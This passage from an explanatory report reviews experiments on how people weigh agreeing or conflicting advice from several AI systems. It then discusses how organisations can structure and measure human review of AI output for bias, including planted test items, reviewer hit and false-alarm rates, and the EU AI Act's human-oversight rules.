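In Solomon Asch's classic experiments from the 1950s, people facing an easy visual task went along with a unanimous wrong group in 37% of trials on average, as Tsuchiya and Baba recount. Psychologists distinguish between conforming because you believe the others are probably right and conforming because you want to fit in. Wanting to fit in should matter less with software, and participants rated the pressure they felt from the AI at only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Some still described feeling pressure, including one who wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along."

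The two-answer format probably made dissent more powerful. If a person disagrees with the majority and only two answers are possible, the dissenting adviser must agree with the person. The dissent therefore gave participants a reason to keep their original answer. On an open question, a dissenting system may disagree with both the majority and the person, and the experiment doesn't show whether that kind of dissent would help.

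### Why a close vote confuses people

When five advisers split four to one, people were significantly more accurate on all three tasks than they had been without advice. When the split was three to two, their accuracy did not rise significantly on any task, and on the income task their average confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Some arithmetic shows how much each vote should count. Suppose the advisers err independently, each is right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each vote then multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and opposing votes cancel out. If the majority leads by m votes,

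chance that the majority is right = 2.33ᵐ / (1 + 2.33ᵐ).

| Vote | Lead | Chance that the majority is right | How often people switched to it (income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 1 | 70% | 54% |
| Two to one | 1 | 70% | 44% |
| Three to two | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Three to none | 3 | 93% | 84% |
| Four to one | 3 | 93% | 74% |
| Five to none | 5 | 99% | 88% |

People responded sensibly to the size of the lead, but at the same lead, they switched less often when they had seen more dissent. A three-to-two vote is no stronger evidence than one adviser's opinion, but the reader has to work through five explanations, two of which contradict the other three. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the reluctance to switch to confusion from too much information. The fall in confidence fits that explanation, but they did not test it directly. Some of the reluctance may also have been justified, because the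 trees learned from the same data and their errors were probably not independent. The trees also presumably split most often on hard cases, where a narrow majority may be right less than 70% of the time.

### Agreement that proves nothing

In that experiment, unanimous panels were highly accurate, so relying on them was partly reasonable. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues removed this justification in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had judged each car in three separate runs, using photographs in one, technical details in another and both in the third. All participants saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two.

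Three independent car experts set the correct answers. The researchers then selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the photo verdict and the technical verdict agreed. Agreement between the two was therefore no evidence that the overall verdict was right.

| | Followed right advice: verdicts hidden | Followed right advice: verdicts shown | Rejected wrong advice: verdicts hidden | Rejected wrong advice: verdicts shown |
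|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two verdicts agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| The two verdicts disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the two verdicts agree made people follow the advice more often and catch a third fewer of its errors, while seeing them disagree made almost no difference. The size of the effect is uncertain because the figures for wrong advice come from only eight cars in each row.

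The participants applied a rule that usually works, as it did in Kohli's test of nine models. They also received no feedback from which they could have learned that it did not hold for these cars. The rule fails in the same way when systems share a bias.

Warning readers about shared sources may not be enough. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after learning that only independent support should count. Readers could make the same mistake when three chatbots rely on one press release.

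### Second opinions

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found almost the opposite in *Does More Advice Help?*, where a second opinion that agreed with an AI system did not increase people's reliance on it, but one that disagreed reduced it. In three experiments, 1,280 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was right about 15 of them. Some also saw a second opinion. In the second experiment, this opinion always came from a crowdworker, but the researchers told some participants that it came from another person and others that it came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference to how much people relied on the first model.

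In the first experiment, even second opinions that usually agreed with the model made people more sceptical of it. They accepted its wrong verdicts less often, by 12 percentage points, but rejected its right verdicts more often, by 6.1 points. This looks like a good exchange until one takes into account that the model was right three times as often as it was wrong:

0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6.1 ≈ −1.6 points.

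The actual change in accuracy was not statistically significant. At the same rates, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the model were right less than about two thirds of the time. In the second experiment, two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than people without them. In one of these two groups, the second opinion was labelled as AI and usually agreed with the first, which made it the closest match to a panel of two similar systems.

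The quality of the second opinions explains part of this. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that the crowdworkers who agreed most with the model were right about 72% of the time. When this group disagreed with the model, the model was still right in 57% of cases. The crowdworkers who agreed least with the model were right only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Someone who chooses a second system because it tends to disagree could also end up with a less accurate second opinion.

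Second opinions worked somewhat better when people had to ask for them. In the third experiment, little more than a third of the people who could ask for one did so at least once. For 31 of them, the second opinions usually agreed with the model. These 31 people accepted 47% of the model's wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for similar people without the option, and did not reject significantly more of its right verdicts. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who asked may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure.

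Presentation may explain why disagreement mattered to Lu's participants and not to Mishra's. In the film study, the second opinion directly contradicted the model's advice. In the car study, the overall verdict came from a run that had used both the photographs and the technical details, so participants may have assumed that the verdict already resolved the conflict. If so, readers will be less cautious when a product lists disagreements beneath a merged answer than when it shows the original answers side by side. Neither experiment compared these two formats.

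### Several answers from one model

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), an early study, provides some of the best evidence that disagreement can make people read more carefully. The researchers gave 252 people one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They generated the passages with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and edited them so that some named the United Kingdom, the correct answer, and others named Germany.

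Contradictory passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability. When people read two passages, contradiction also improved their scores on questions about the content. With three passages, it had no significant effect on scores, although one participant in that group said the differences "forced me to stop and consider" the information. The benefit with two passages is uncertain because average scores were similar for consistent and contradictory passages, and the benefit appeared only after a statistical adjustment for factors such as how many passages were correct and which came first. The experiment also used only one question.

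The passages' effect on people's final answers is less encouraging. When all the passages gave the same answer and it differed from a person's first answer, 54 of 57 people adopted it. When three passages split two to one, 27 of 38 people (71%) switched to the majority's answer when it was right, and 11 of 16 (69%) did so when it was wrong. Dissent therefore made people less likely to follow the majority, but not noticeably better at telling whether the majority was right.

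*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) studied 19 people, most of them graduate students. Each saw a single GPT-4 answer and two sets of ten answers to the same question. The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, but a study this small could detect only a very large effect. In interviews, several participants took consistency as a sign of accuracy. One said that if the main answer was always the same, they "wouldn't even check Google". Variation led one participant to conclude that the model had no idea what it was talking about and another to conclude that it was knowledgeable.

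One of the questions was a riddle about which of three people has an elder brother. Of the ten answers the paper prints, eight begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family. A reader who trusted the most common answer would have been wrong.

People can also use contradictions within a single answer to judge whether to trust it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious.

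Links to sources were more useful because they led people to rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. Readers can check a source, whereas a second system's verdict may only add another opinion.

### Better judgement or only less trust

The results of these experiments differ on whether conflicting advice improves accuracy, partly because the experiments use different comparisons. Tsuchiya and Baba compared divided advice with no advice, and found that people did better after a two-to-one vote than before it. Lu and colleagues used a harder test, comparing two opinions with one.

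Accuracy also combines how much people follow advice with how well they distinguish right advice from wrong. The table separates the two. Its first four rows cover only people whose own first answer differed from the majority's, while the last row covers everyone who saw the separate verdicts.

| Study and task | Advice agrees: followed when right | Advice agrees: followed when wrong | Advice conflicts: followed when right | Advice conflicts: followed when wrong |
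|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya and Baba, income, three advisers | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, reoffending, three advisers | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, dating, three advisers | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |
| Lee and colleagues, three passages | 92% | 89% | 71% | 69% |
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | 80% | 75% | 69% | 53% |

Across the studies, disagreement mainly lowers trust. If it improved people's judgement, they would follow right advice much more often than wrong advice when the advisers disagreed, but in the first four rows the difference is only 2 to 6 percentage points. It is 16 points for the car prices, but it was 15 points among people who could not see the disagreement, so something about the cars or their prices probably made those errors easier to spot. Many of the figures for wrong advice come from few cases, so small differences between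 them mean little.

Lower trust can be useful when the advice is often wrong, but readers become cautious at the wrong time. They become cautious when systems disagree, which can happen when only one system has a particular bias. When all the systems share a bias, their agreement reassures readers.

### The missing experiments on slant

None of these six studies tested how people respond to slanted answers from several real models. Most of their questions had a right answer, and their advisers were decision trees, crowdworkers or a single language model. Kim and colleagues prepared their answers with both ChatGPT and Perplexity but presented them as coming from one invented model. The reoffending profiles in Tsuchiya and Baba's Japanese experiment included race, so the data might show whether a unanimous panel made people harsher towards one group, but they reported only overall accuracy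 and reliance.

The study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall comes closer, since participants saw pairs of real models' answers to political questions. They judged the answers' slant, but the study did not measure whether comparing the answers changed what they believed or decided.

Agreement among AI systems may persuade people less on contested questions than on questions with a right answer, such as a person's income or the price of a car. Tsuchiya and Baba describe a 2024 study by Song, Tan and colleagues in which groups of AI agents discussed social issues with participants. The participants seemed to regard the AI as a tool and did not treat agreement among the agents as a sign of reliability. The study also suggests that larger groups of agents can provoke resistance or polarisation, so adding systems might harden a reader's opinion instead of correcting it.

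Having several answers also makes it easier for reviewers to choose one they already agree with. One of Lee's participants thought an answer might be correct because it matched what they already believed. One of Swoopes's participants trusted a set of ten answers more than a single one because "I can always find some information that I really approve of." Someone who chooses this way on the Nobel question can be corrected by a reference book, but no reference book can settle whether to tax carbon. A reader could ask five systems about the tax, adopt the answer closest to their own opinion, and mistake it for a balanced view.

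## Arranging human review and measuring what it catches

Whoever sets up a review decides what reviewers see, in what order, and whether they work alone. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from studies of factual questions, salaries and job candidates rather than slanted AI answers. An organisation can get the missing evidence by testing its own reviewers on items whose slant it already knows.

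### Answering before seeing the system's answer

A reviewer who writes down an answer before reading the system's can then compare the two. The reviewer's answer could be a number for a cost estimate, or a list of the points a complete summary must cover, like the one the Aldermere residents drew up.

Having reviewers answer first is a weaker precaution than it looks. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies in which everyone answered first and many people still came to accept the AI's mistakes. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In these studies, participants already believed that the AI was probably right, because they knew it was correct most of the time, but not always. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each had two possible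 answers, and the AI chose the right one 75% of the time.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then questioned a chatbot and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the answer the model gave when asked directly. The model's direct answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, or 192 cases in all, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 were due to luck, a mistaken click, prior knowledge or a broken rule. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the 192 cases, people caught the error by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the chatbot told them.

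In the second study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions. They gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Afterward, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have gained confidence whenever they found support for any of its claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so this kind of checking can increase confidence in a false conclusion. Offering some participants a $15 bonus per correct answer did not prevent this.

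The freelancers scored 73 to 74% on average. Ten other people, who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, averaged 73%, but their individual scores varied far more, from 50% to 90%. The best two beat all 106 people who had seen the answers. This is weak evidence because the group of ten was small and recruited separately. But if reading the same answer makes reviewers' judgments more alike, a second reviewer will add less than expected.

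Neither study measures how much answering first helps, because everyone in both studies answered first. The surest benefit of answering first is that it provides a record of how often reviewers change their minds and in which direction. It is probably better to withhold the system's answer until the reviewer has finished checking the original sources, because people in the second study did their research after seeing GPT-4's conclusion.

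Reading the model's arguments for each answer before the conversation started helped people in the chatbot study a little. The half who did this moved less towards the model's own answer and were more often right when it was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer can copy this by asking a system for the best case against its own conclusion.

Asking GPT-4 how to check its work was less useful. Half of the freelancers received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people verify its answer. The questions did not improve their accuracy, and slightly lowered it among those in the first wave. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to help.

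A reviewer's own knowledge may matter more than any procedure. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Much of the success could have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. If so, the most useful reviewer of the Aldermere briefing is someone with knowledge the systems lack, such as what traffic is like outside the two schools.

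### Matched answers side by side

An answer that looks reasonable alone can look one-sided next to its counterpart. The best-known experiment on this kind of comparison is about hiring. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012; published in *Management Science* in 2016), 554 American students acted as employers. The candidates were other students who had done two rounds of either sums or a word-search puzzle. Each employer learned a candidate's sex and first-round score, then chose between that candidate and a random person from the pool. Employers earned a dollar for every correct answer the person they chose had given in the second round.

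The average first-round score was 10, and each candidate had scored 9 or 10. Men and women performed about equally well on both tasks. Some employers saw one candidate, while others saw a man and a woman together, one who had scored 10 and one who had scored 9. The table shows how often employers chose each of two candidates for the sums task.

| Candidate | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
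| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |

Employers who saw one candidate at a time relied on the stereotype that men are better at sums, while those who saw two together relied on the scores. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers who saw one candidate at a time chose the weaker candidate, compared with 8% of those who saw two.

Part of that fall is arithmetic, because employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two. The evidence that employers gave more weight to scores is also stronger than the evidence that they relied less on stereotypes. When the researchers tested both changes in the same analysis, only the first remained significant.

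Comparison may not help when there is no relevant difference to find. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people compared about equally good candidates side by side and still largely followed the biased AI. The employers in Bohnet's experiment could see that one candidate had scored higher. They were also making their own choices, so that experiment does not show whether a side-by-side view helps people notice bias in someone else's choices.

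A matched pair of AI answers can show reviewers the relevant difference. If system B warns about lost trade under a left-wing mayor but not under a right-wing one, neither answer seems odd alone, but a reviewer who sees both has an obvious reason to ask why only one includes the warning.

The organiser can also replace each party's name with "the mayor's party", so that the reviewer judges which text is more favourable without knowing which party it favours. If reviewers keep rating the same party's text as more favourable, their own politics cannot easily explain the result.

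### Hiding which system wrote what

The same reasoning supports hiding the systems' names, because a reviewer who expects Grok to lean right may find a rightward lean in a neutral paragraph. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Bohnet and colleagues cite research on orchestras, where blind evaluation made women more likely to be chosen. In a film-review experiment by Lu and colleagues, however, labelling a second opinion as human or AI made no significant difference.

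Hiding the systems' names takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if the gain is small. But a reviewer who doesn't know that two answers came from the same company may take their agreement for independent support. The organiser can avoid this by revealing the names once the reviewers have recorded their verdicts. Even with the names hidden, a reviewer who uses a system every day may recognise it by its headings, stock phrases and tone.

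### Single cases and totals

Some bias is almost impossible to see one case at a time, because each case has an innocent explanation. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) notes that the evidence in specific cases is often ambiguous. In 1986, Faye Crosby and colleagues published an experiment on how the format of the evidence affects what people see in it. Gilbert describes the design of several such studies in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*. In these studies, students received data on sex, performance and salary from an invented company where sex discrimination was widespread in all ten departments. Half saw all the data in one large table, and the others saw one department at a time. Those with the large table were much more likely to notice the discrimination.

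The large table lets a reader see patterns across departments that chance is unlikely to explain. If women earn slightly less than equally good men in one department, chance could easily be the reason. But if chance alone decided the direction of each gap, all ten departments would favour the same sex only about once in 500 times (2 × 0.5¹⁰). A reader who goes through the departments one at a time and forgets the earlier ones cannot notice this pattern.

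Some patterns of discrimination are hard to see even in a large table. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, Rutte and colleagues (1994) also showed people qualifications and salaries from ten invented departments, where one sex was underpaid for its qualifications. People easily detected the discrimination when the better-qualified sex in a department earned less. They found it harder to detect when that sex earned more, but not as much more as its qualifications deserved.

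Suppose a company normally pays €2,000 more for each extra year of experience, and the men in both departments have six years and earn €50,000.

| Department | Women's experience | Fair pay for the women | Actual pay | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 years | €52,000 | €49,000 | €3,000 |
| B | 9 years | €56,000 | €53,000 | €3,000 |

The shortfall is the same, but a reader will notice it more easily in department A, where more experienced women earn less than the men. In department B they earn more than the men, so the reader has to calculate the shortfall to see it. Bias in AI shortlists can be hard to see for the same reason. If women make up 55% of those invited, the list seems to favor them unless the reader knows they were 70% of the best-qualified applicants.

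Totals can also suggest bias where there is none. For example, a system might invite 60% of applicants for sales jobs and 20% of applicants for research jobs, regardless of sex. If 80 men apply for sales and 20 for research, while 20 women apply for sales and 80 for research, the system invites 52 men and 28 women. The totals suggest bias against women, although the system treated men and women alike in both departments. The students in the experiments Gilbert describes had a table covering every department, so the results support showing all the details together rather than only a grand total.

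An organisation also cannot rely on the people affected to report a pattern of bias. Gilbert recounts research by Crosby in the 1980s on 182 men and 163 women with comparable jobs, education and training. The women earned significantly less, and most called sex discrimination a serious social problem, but only 13 felt that they and women in general were shortchanged. A rejected applicant knows even less, because they see only one decision and have nothing to compare it with.

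### Testing reviewers with planted items

The organiser can measure what a review catches by planting items with a known slant among sound ones and counting the items reviewers flag. This tests what reviewers do, unlike the implicit association test, whose scores did not predict people's choices in the hiring experiment.

The organiser starts with answers that people of different views accept as fair, then makes a slanted version of some of them. One edit might remove a side effect from a drug summary, another might replace "charge" with "tax on drivers", and a third might strengthen the caveats on only one side of an argument. The slants should run in both directions. If they all favoured the left, a reviewer who distrusts everything from the left would score well for the wrong reason. Showing the slanted version of each item to half of the reviewers and the fair version to the others also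 helps the organiser tell a well-hidden slant from a difficult subject.

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 items, of which 40 are slanted.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Sound | 24 | 136 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

The hit rate, the share of slanted items the reviewer flags, is 22/40, or 55%. The false alarm rate, the share of sound items the reviewer flags, is 24/160, or 15%. Of the 46 flags, 22 (48%) are correct.

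The last figure depends heavily on how common slant is. If only 5% of real items are slanted, a set of 1,000 contains 50 slanted items and 950 sound ones. At the same rates, the reviewer flags about 28 of the slanted items and 143 of the sound ones, so only about 16% of the flags are right. An editor who receives about five false alarms for every correct flag may soon stop reading them. An unflagged item is also only mildly reassuring, because the chance that it is slanted falls only from 5% to 2.7%.

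Reviewers may catch a smaller share of problems in real work than in a test, because they may be less alert when they find a problem in one item in twenty rather than one in five. Scattering a few planted items through their ordinary workload gives a more realistic hit rate, as long as somebody removes them before publication.

A reviewer's hit rate doesn't show how well they tell slanted items from sound ones unless it is read alongside their false alarm rate. Suppose a training course raises the share of slanted items a reviewer flags from 55% to 75%, but also raises the share of sound items they wrongly flag from 15% to 35%. The reviewer catches more slant but is no better at telling the two apart, because the gap between the rates is still 40 points. Disagreement between AI systems often had a similar effect on people.

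Small tests are also unreliable. With 40 slanted items, the standard error of a 55% hit rate is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40), or about 8 points, so the reviewer's true rate could well be anywhere from 40 to 70%. To tell a reviewer who catches 55% from one who catches 65%, the organiser would need about 190 slanted items for each. Ranking individual reviewers is therefore rarely worthwhile. Comparing two arrangements is easier because the organiser can pool results from many reviewers. For example, reviewers could see the AI's verdict immediately on half of the items and only after giving their own verdict on the rest.

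Omissions need a separate hit rate. A reviewer who caught 18 of 20 planted items with loaded words, but only 4 of 20 that left something out, would have an overall hit rate of 55%. That rate alone would not show how little the review protects readers against omissions.

On contested questions, a test with planted slant measures how much reviewers agree with whoever planted it. That is acceptable if the standard is explicit, such as equal space for both sides. If the organiser marks whatever they dislike as slanted, the reviewer who shares their opinions will score best.

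### Two reviewers who work apart

A second reviewer can raise either the number of catches or the reliability of the flags, depending on the rule for combining verdicts. Suppose two reviewers both have the rates above and err independently. If a flag from either is enough, they miss a slanted item only when both miss it, so they catch 1 − 0.45², or 80%. The false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.85², or 28%. If both must flag an item, the rates fall to 30% and 2%. For 1,000 real items of which 50 are slanted, this gives:

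| Rule | Slanted items flagged | Sound items flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 28 | 143 | 16% |
| Either of two reviewers | 40 | 264 | 13% |
| Both reviewers | 15 | 21 | 41% |

The "either" rule suits cases where a missed slant would do a lot of harm and a second look takes little effort, such as a briefing that thousands of voters will read. The "both" rule suits accusations, such as a public claim that a newspaper's AI summaries are biased.

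Real reviewers are not fully independent. If their verdicts correlate at 0.4 on both slanted and sound items, the "either" rule catches about 70% of slanted items instead of 80%, and its false alarm rate is 23%. The organiser can measure this correlation on the planted items, as with a panel of AI systems.

Having reviewers record their verdicts before they confer protects some of their independence, since hearing one agreeing or dissenting opinion can change how people respond to everything else. Choosing reviewers with different views may protect more of it. People examine an argument less closely when they like its conclusion, so two supporters of the road charge will probably overlook the same favourable omission, while an opponent will look for it. The opponent may also flag fair sentences that favour the charge. An item flagged by both a supporter and an opponent is therefore a stronger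 candidate for correction than one flagged by two supporters.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

In European Union law, *Article 14* (European Commission, 2026) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. Providers must also supply the system in a form that enables overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

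The article requires separate reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of this applies yet. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. That date covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review explains. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers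 and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amending law made two other changes that affect review. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The law also extends the permission to process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. This permission previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, and now also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as other AI systems. An employer cannot compare invitation rates by ethnic group without knowing applicants' ethnicity, so the wider permission may do more to expose bias than the duty of awareness.

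Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the awareness duty is poorly targeted because it falls explicitly on the provider. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the organisation using the system controls workload, training and accountability, which also affect over-reliance. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as requiring only a notice to users. The experiments in which warnings failed to reduce the influence of biased suggestions suggest that such a notice would achieve little.

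The duty is also hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely proves that someone deferred too much to a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check time stamps for signs that an overseer approved decisions too quickly to have read them. Since the article requires oversight to be effective, they read it as requiring measures that work, and they want future technical standards to refer to current research on how people use AI. Planted items would give an organisation direct evidence of whether its measures work, though the article does not mention them.

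Pushing overseers to distrust AI is also risky. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers could protect themselves by designing systems that encourage overseers to overrule the AI too often, at the expense of the people the decisions affect. More broadly, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute, says in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

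### Which checks to give to people

Statistical tests should handle biases that exist only across many cases, such as different treatment of names or parties, estimates that run too high, and invitation rates that differ by group. A reviewer reading one shortlist after another is unlikely to notice that invitations favour men by eight percentage points, but a computer can quickly calculate the gap and its standard error.

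People have to interpret the results of fairness tests. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which ten women and ten men apply and a system invites three women and four men. The women's invitation rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as unfair under the provider's 80% threshold, but seven invitations cannot be divided more evenly between two groups. Someone has to notice that the threshold makes no sense for such small numbers. People also have to decide whether a difference between groups is justified, as when a question about the US draft calls for different answers for men and women.

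People are also well suited to checking individual texts if they have something to check against, such as an original document or a list of required points. If they are only asked whether a text "seems biased", their answers will depend more on their own opinions.

The statistical tests should cover the final decisions as well as the AI's recommendations. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, an audit of the software alone would have missed the effect of the professionals who used it.
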